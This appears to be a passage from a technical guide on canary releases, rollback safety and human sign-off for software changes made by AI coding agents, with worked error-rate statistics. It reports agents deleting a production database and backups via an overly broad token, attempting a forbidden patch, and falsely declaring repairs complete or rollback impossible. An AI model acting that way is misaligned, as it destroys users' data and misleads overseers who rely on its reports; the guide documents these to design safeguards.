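| | Limited reach | Wide reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Restoring the old build undoes the harm** | No person needed, such as for new wording on one help page | One person signs off, such as for a new layout of the whole shop |
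| **Harm remains after restoring it** | One person signs off, such as for a correction to ten customers' invoices | Two people sign off, and one of them tries the change on a copy of the production data, such as for a change to the customer database |

Every release has to pass the gate, and a second agent can check the claims in all four groups. If a claim about a requested feature has no record, the release waits until someone has tried the feature, even if the release belongs in the top-left group. When it's unclear which group a release belongs to, it goes in the stricter one. Nobody has tested this exact rule, so a team should record which releases it sends to people for checking and what those people find, then adjust the boundaries.

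The discount field needs a person to check it because a wrong total could overcharge customers, and restoring the old page wouldn't return their money. Payments, deleted data, leaked passwords and emails to customers belong in the bottom row for the same reason. Changes to the gate itself have wide reach because a fault there could let through every later mistake.

The agent shouldn't decide which group its release belongs to, since it may misjudge that as easily as a test result. The deployment service can make a first decision from a protected list of files and the systems they affect. The list has to reflect what the code can break rather than how small the change looks, since even the small heart animation in Meiklejohn's app affected every page.

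## Releasing in stages and undoing a bad release

The heart animation blanked every page of Meiklejohn's app for all users at once. If he had first released it to one user in 20, the rest would have kept a working app while he found the fault. A canary release sends every new version to a small share of users first. The engineer Brooker (2022) points out that releasing gradually limits how far a fault spreads, though it doesn't make the fault less likely. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that the navigation company Waze estimates canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

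For the invented web shop, a canary release has four steps:

1. The deployment service sends the new build to servers that handle 5% of customers. Everyone else stays on the old version.
2. It reads the digest of the running program on each of these servers and compares it with the digest that the gate approved.
3. It compares the errors of the two versions over the same period.
4. It widens the release or rolls back, following a rule that the team fixed beforehand.

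Without the digest check, the service may compare the old version with itself and find nothing wrong, much like the agent that relied on a healthy result for an older commit. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* says many deployment tools can report success once a minimum number of servers are healthy. Its author checked every server when he coordinated a change to how servers communicate in DynamoDB, Amazon's database service.

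### Comparing the new version with the old

If a new version fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, it adds about one percentage point to the overall error rate, which can look like ordinary noise. Google's *Canarying Releases* uses this example to explain why a team must count errors separately for each version. Google also advises against switching everyone over and comparing errors before and after, because Monday's traffic differs from Sunday's regardless of the software.

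Some requests fail even when nothing is wrong, so the rule needs a limit. Say the old version fails on 0.5% of requests and the canary receives 4,000 requests a day. If failures are independent, two possible limits would work as follows:

| Canary requests | Failures expected from a good release | Roll back at | Good releases rolled back | Releases with twice the errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
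| 1,000 (six hours) | 5 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 4,000 (one day) | 20 | 30 | 2% | 96% |

With only six hours of traffic, the team would miss nearly half of the releases that double the error rate. A full day also includes the busiest hours, when performance faults are most likely to appear. The team would detect a badly broken version much sooner. If every request failed, the canary would reach 30 failures in about 11 minutes.

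Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* recommends using the first stage to look for severe faults, such as a fivefold rise in crashes, and later stages of 10%, 50% and 100% to look for smaller differences. The shop's rule for its first stage could be:

```
wrong digest on any canary server     -> roll back
30 failures within 4,000 requests     -> roll back
scripted purchase fails twice         -> roll back
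under 4,000 requests after two days   -> hold, call a person
otherwise, after at least one day     -> widen to 10%
```

The team has to set the limits before the release, because someone who has already seen 34 failures can easily find a reason to call them unrelated. Teams that track many measures can combine them into one score. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source deployment tool, suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a lower threshold of 75 for marginal results, then adjusting both to the application.

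### What 300 clean orders show

A canary without a single failure can still hide a fault. If each order fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n orders all succeed is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. After 300 clean orders, the team can rule out only failure rates above about 1%. In a shop with 2,000 orders a day, about 20 could still fail every day after the full release.

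Rarely used features are harder to judge. If one order in 50 uses a gift card, a 5% canary in this shop sees 100 orders a day but only two with a gift card:

| Clean uses | Failure rates still possible | Time needed for any orders | Time needed for gift-card orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Up to 39% | 1.5 hours | 3 days |
| 30 | Up to 10% | 7 hours | 15 days |
| 300 | Up to 1% | 3 days | 150 days |

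The first row uses the exact formula because 3/n is too rough for so few uses. Three days of clean orders could look reassuring even if gift cards fail more than a third of the time. If only one order in 1,000 uses some other feature, there is a 74% chance that none of 300 orders will use it.

The bound also assumes the orders are independent. If one customer repeats the same order ten times, the team learns little more than from a single order.

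### What error rates miss

The missing discount field that got past the gate would also get past this comparison, because neither version reports an error. Google's automatic comparison service has the same limit by design. According to *Canary Analysis* (2018), it tests whether the new version is meaningfully worse than the old one, not whether it is healthy in absolute terms. A wrong total also goes unnoticed if the server returns it with a success code.

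For existing features, it helps to count successes as well as errors. If a release accidentally removes the gift-card field, no request fails, but gift-card payments stop. With the field in place, 300 orders would include no gift-card payments only about 0.2% of the time, so a count of zero is a good reason to roll back.

A new feature has no earlier count to compare against, so the team needs a scripted user journey, a program that uses the live site as a customer would. For the discount field, the script opens the shop on a canary server, puts a 50-euro product in the basket, enters a 10% voucher and checks that the total is 45 euros. It then places the order and checks that the database holds the same total. The journey fails if the field is missing or the total is wrong, even when the server logs no error.

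If the script runs every ten minutes, it tries the voucher 144 times a day, but these runs aren't independent because they all use the same product and voucher. Even 300 clean runs wouldn't show that the discount works for a basket with two products. Whoever writes the script should work from the original request, not from the agent's code.

Google warns that artificial traffic on a billing system can lead to real charges for customers. The script should therefore use its own account and a test payment method, and mark each order so that nobody ships it. A test payment may skip part of the real payment process, so after a change to payments, a staff member should also make a small real purchase on the canary and refund it.

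### What a rollback leaves behind

Restoring the old build doesn't reverse what the new one has already done. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, whoever restores it must be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. Many releases include a step that breaks at least one of these conditions:

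| Step | Why restoring the old build isn't enough | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| A database migration, which changes how the database stores its data | The old program may be unable to read the new data | Split the change into two releases |
| A message to customers | They may already have read it and acted on it | Delay messages until the canary passes, and send a correction if one was wrong |
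| A published software package | Other developers may already have installed it | Publish a trial version first, and replace a faulty version with a new one |

A migration can also harm customers outside the canary, because both versions normally share one database. If the new version renames a column that the old one needs, the 95% of customers still on the old version will get errors.

AWS avoids this by splitting the change into two releases. Suppose the shop wants to store its orders in a new format. The first release can read both formats but still writes the old one, and the second starts writing the new one. If the second release fails, the team can return to the first, which can read all the orders. The team can't go back any further once the database contains orders in the new format, so AWS usually waits a few days between the two releases.

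AWS also rehearses the rollback. On a test system with several servers, it installs the new version on about half of them, then on all of them, and then returns every server to the old version while simulated traffic continues. Willison (2022) quotes a paper on DynamoDB which explains that a rollback may not return the system to exactly its earlier state, and that teams often forget to test this.

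Restoring a backup of the database is riskier than restoring a build. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back its earlier contents exactly but erased legitimate changes others had made since. The shop would lose any orders customers had placed since the backup.

A backup also has to be stored where the agent can't delete it. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent at the company PocketOS found an access token with overly broad permissions and deleted a storage volume that held both the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data from its own separate backups.

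Messages and packages are simpler because they can't be taken back. Package registries such as npm and PyPI don't let a publisher reuse a version number, so the team has to release the correction under a new one. A person can't unread an email, as Vanlightly observes, so the shop should announce its vouchers by email only after the new checkout has reached all customers and the user journey still passes.

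### Who may trigger a rollback

The deployment service should roll back automatically when a limit is reached, and any developer on duty should be able to order a rollback. An agent may request one too, because returning to a build with valid receipts usually carries little risk. The exception is a build that can't read the current data, so the service needs a list of builds that are still safe to restore. The agent shouldn't be able to cancel a rollback or change the limits.

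Agents can be slow to roll back even when they have found the fault. In *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents looked after running web services while a program introduced about 60 faults per run, including code changes that had passed their unit tests. In the main runs, no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults before the program removed them. One agent rolled back a bad deployment within about three minutes, and the service recovered. Another agent faced the same type of fault and identified the right service, but it first tried two useless configuration changes and a forbidden patch, and its rollback came too late to count.

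The load was deliberately heavy and the models were not the strongest available, so the 2.4% figure is weak evidence about a single bad release. But a fixed rule would have rolled back without trying the other repairs first.

### What proves that a rollback worked

Agents often claim too early that they have repaired a service. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) gave ten current combinations of model and harness an hour to repair planted faults in running applications. It then tested each repair with fresh traffic and, depending on the fault, restarted the service or triggered the fault again. In 756 of the 1,948 failed attempts, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits. In 782, the repair failed after the restart or when the fault was triggered again. Some attempts had both problems.

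In tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the necessary repair in 595 attempts and declared 549 of these complete. The agents were repairing faults that the researchers had planted, not their own releases, but a rollback can go wrong in the same ways. Before anyone accepts that one has worked, the records should show that:

- every server is running the restored digest;
- errors under new traffic are back at their earlier level;
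- the scripted journey for the old version passes;
- the same results hold after a restart.

Sometimes a command succeeds but its confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated this and had the software around the agent retry the command. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, retrying duplicated the action in 66% of trials. The duplicates disappeared when every simulated service could recognise a repeated request. A rollback command should therefore name the build it restores, because repeating "restore build 9c41" does no harm, while repeating "go back one version" takes the shop back two.

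Built-in undo functions need scrutiny too. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) collected 15 public reports of people using an agent tool's rollback or undo function in real work, and only one described a full recovery. People mostly report these attempts when they go wrong, so 1 in 15 is not an estimate of the success rate. When one user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own unsaved changes to the project.

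A claim that rollback is impossible also needs proof, as the Replit case showed. Good evidence would be a refusal, with a reason, from the deployment service, or a failed attempt to restore a copy of the data. Someone with access to the backups should make that attempt, because the agent may not know what it changed. In Kaya and colleagues' experiments with small models, the agents left no usable account in at least 20% of the trials where they caused damage.
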